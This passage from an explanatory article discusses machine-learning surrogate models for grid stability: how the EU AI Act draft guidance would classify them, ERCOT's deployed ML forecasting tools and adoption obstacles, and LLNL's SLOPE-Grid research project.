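A surrogate that disconnected customers automatically would very likely be high-risk, since it would act directly to limit harm. One that only ranks contingencies for a solver that eventually runs them all would very likely not be high-risk. A surrogate that clears contingencies so that nobody simulates them is harder to classify. It supports decisions about grid stability, like the system in the first row, but leaves the operator in charge, like the system in the second row.

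The Commission reasons that the grid can operate safely without the outage warning, and that a wrong warning doesn't cause an outage. That is true of a false alarm, but the Commission does not consider missed alarms. When a surrogate has replaced solver runs, a missed alarm is the dangerous mistake, and the grid may no longer be safe to operate without the surrogate because those runs have stopped. The draft accepts that a malfunction of the imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but excludes the forecast because the link to harm is not direct enough. Together, the examples suggest that most screening surrogates would escape the high-risk rules, which seems too lenient for a surrogate whose "safe" results nobody checks.

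The European Commission notes in the draft that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, so the examples may still change.

### What grid operators use today

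No grid operator appears to have published an account of relying on a dynamic surrogate for real decisions. ERCOT's review distinguishes the tools the operator already uses from those it might use one day. By August 2025, ERCOT had deployed machine learning to forecast how much energy its batteries hold and how much power large flexible loads will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. These tools forecast inputs to the grid, not its response to a disturbance.

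ERCOT's forecasting tools average the results of seven models, and a separate neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT has therefore accepted that unusual conditions may need a different model. Operators could also treat a wide spread among the seven results as a warning, though the review mentions only the average.

Most of the pricing anomalies that ERCOT investigated came from wrong input data, and its existing rule-based checks could leave some problems undetected for more than six months. A tool for detecting errors in market prices was still in development. Checks on surrogates could miss wrong inputs too. A wrong input within the training range would pass a range check, and the models would probably still agree, since each would make an ordinary prediction for the wrong grid.

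The review lists faster optimal power flow only as a potential use. ERCOT says its present calculation is slow enough to limit the scope of real-time studies, the problem that steady-state surrogates are meant to solve. Two other ideas are more closely related to grid dynamics. One would correct ERCOT's existing inertia forecast, and the other would learn how loads behave during disturbances to set the parameters of conventional load models. Both would improve the solver's inputs without replacing it, which is a much safer way to use a learned model. ERCOT calls its assessments of all these ideas preliminary.

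The obstacles ERCOT lists include incomplete and inconsistent data, the need to keep tuning models as the grid changes, and a shortage of staff who can develop and use machine-learning tools. ERCOT also says adoption has been slow partly because engineers find the models hard to interpret. Most of these obstacles also apply to the safeguards. Someone has to choose the alarm threshold, renew the calibration set after each change to the grid, and notice when the share of flagged cases starts to rise.

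Research projects have gone further than operators. LLNL's SLOPE-Grid, a three-year project with Dartmouth College and Argonne National Laboratory, simulates contingencies in advance and trains surrogates on the results to estimate the risk of instability. During an emergency, the surrogates would supply those estimates to the program that decides how to dispatch power. The team includes error estimates in both phases and feeds data from new contingencies back into training. It has demonstrated the system on simulated wildfires in California, but is still trying to train surrogates for grids of realistic size without an excessive number of cases.
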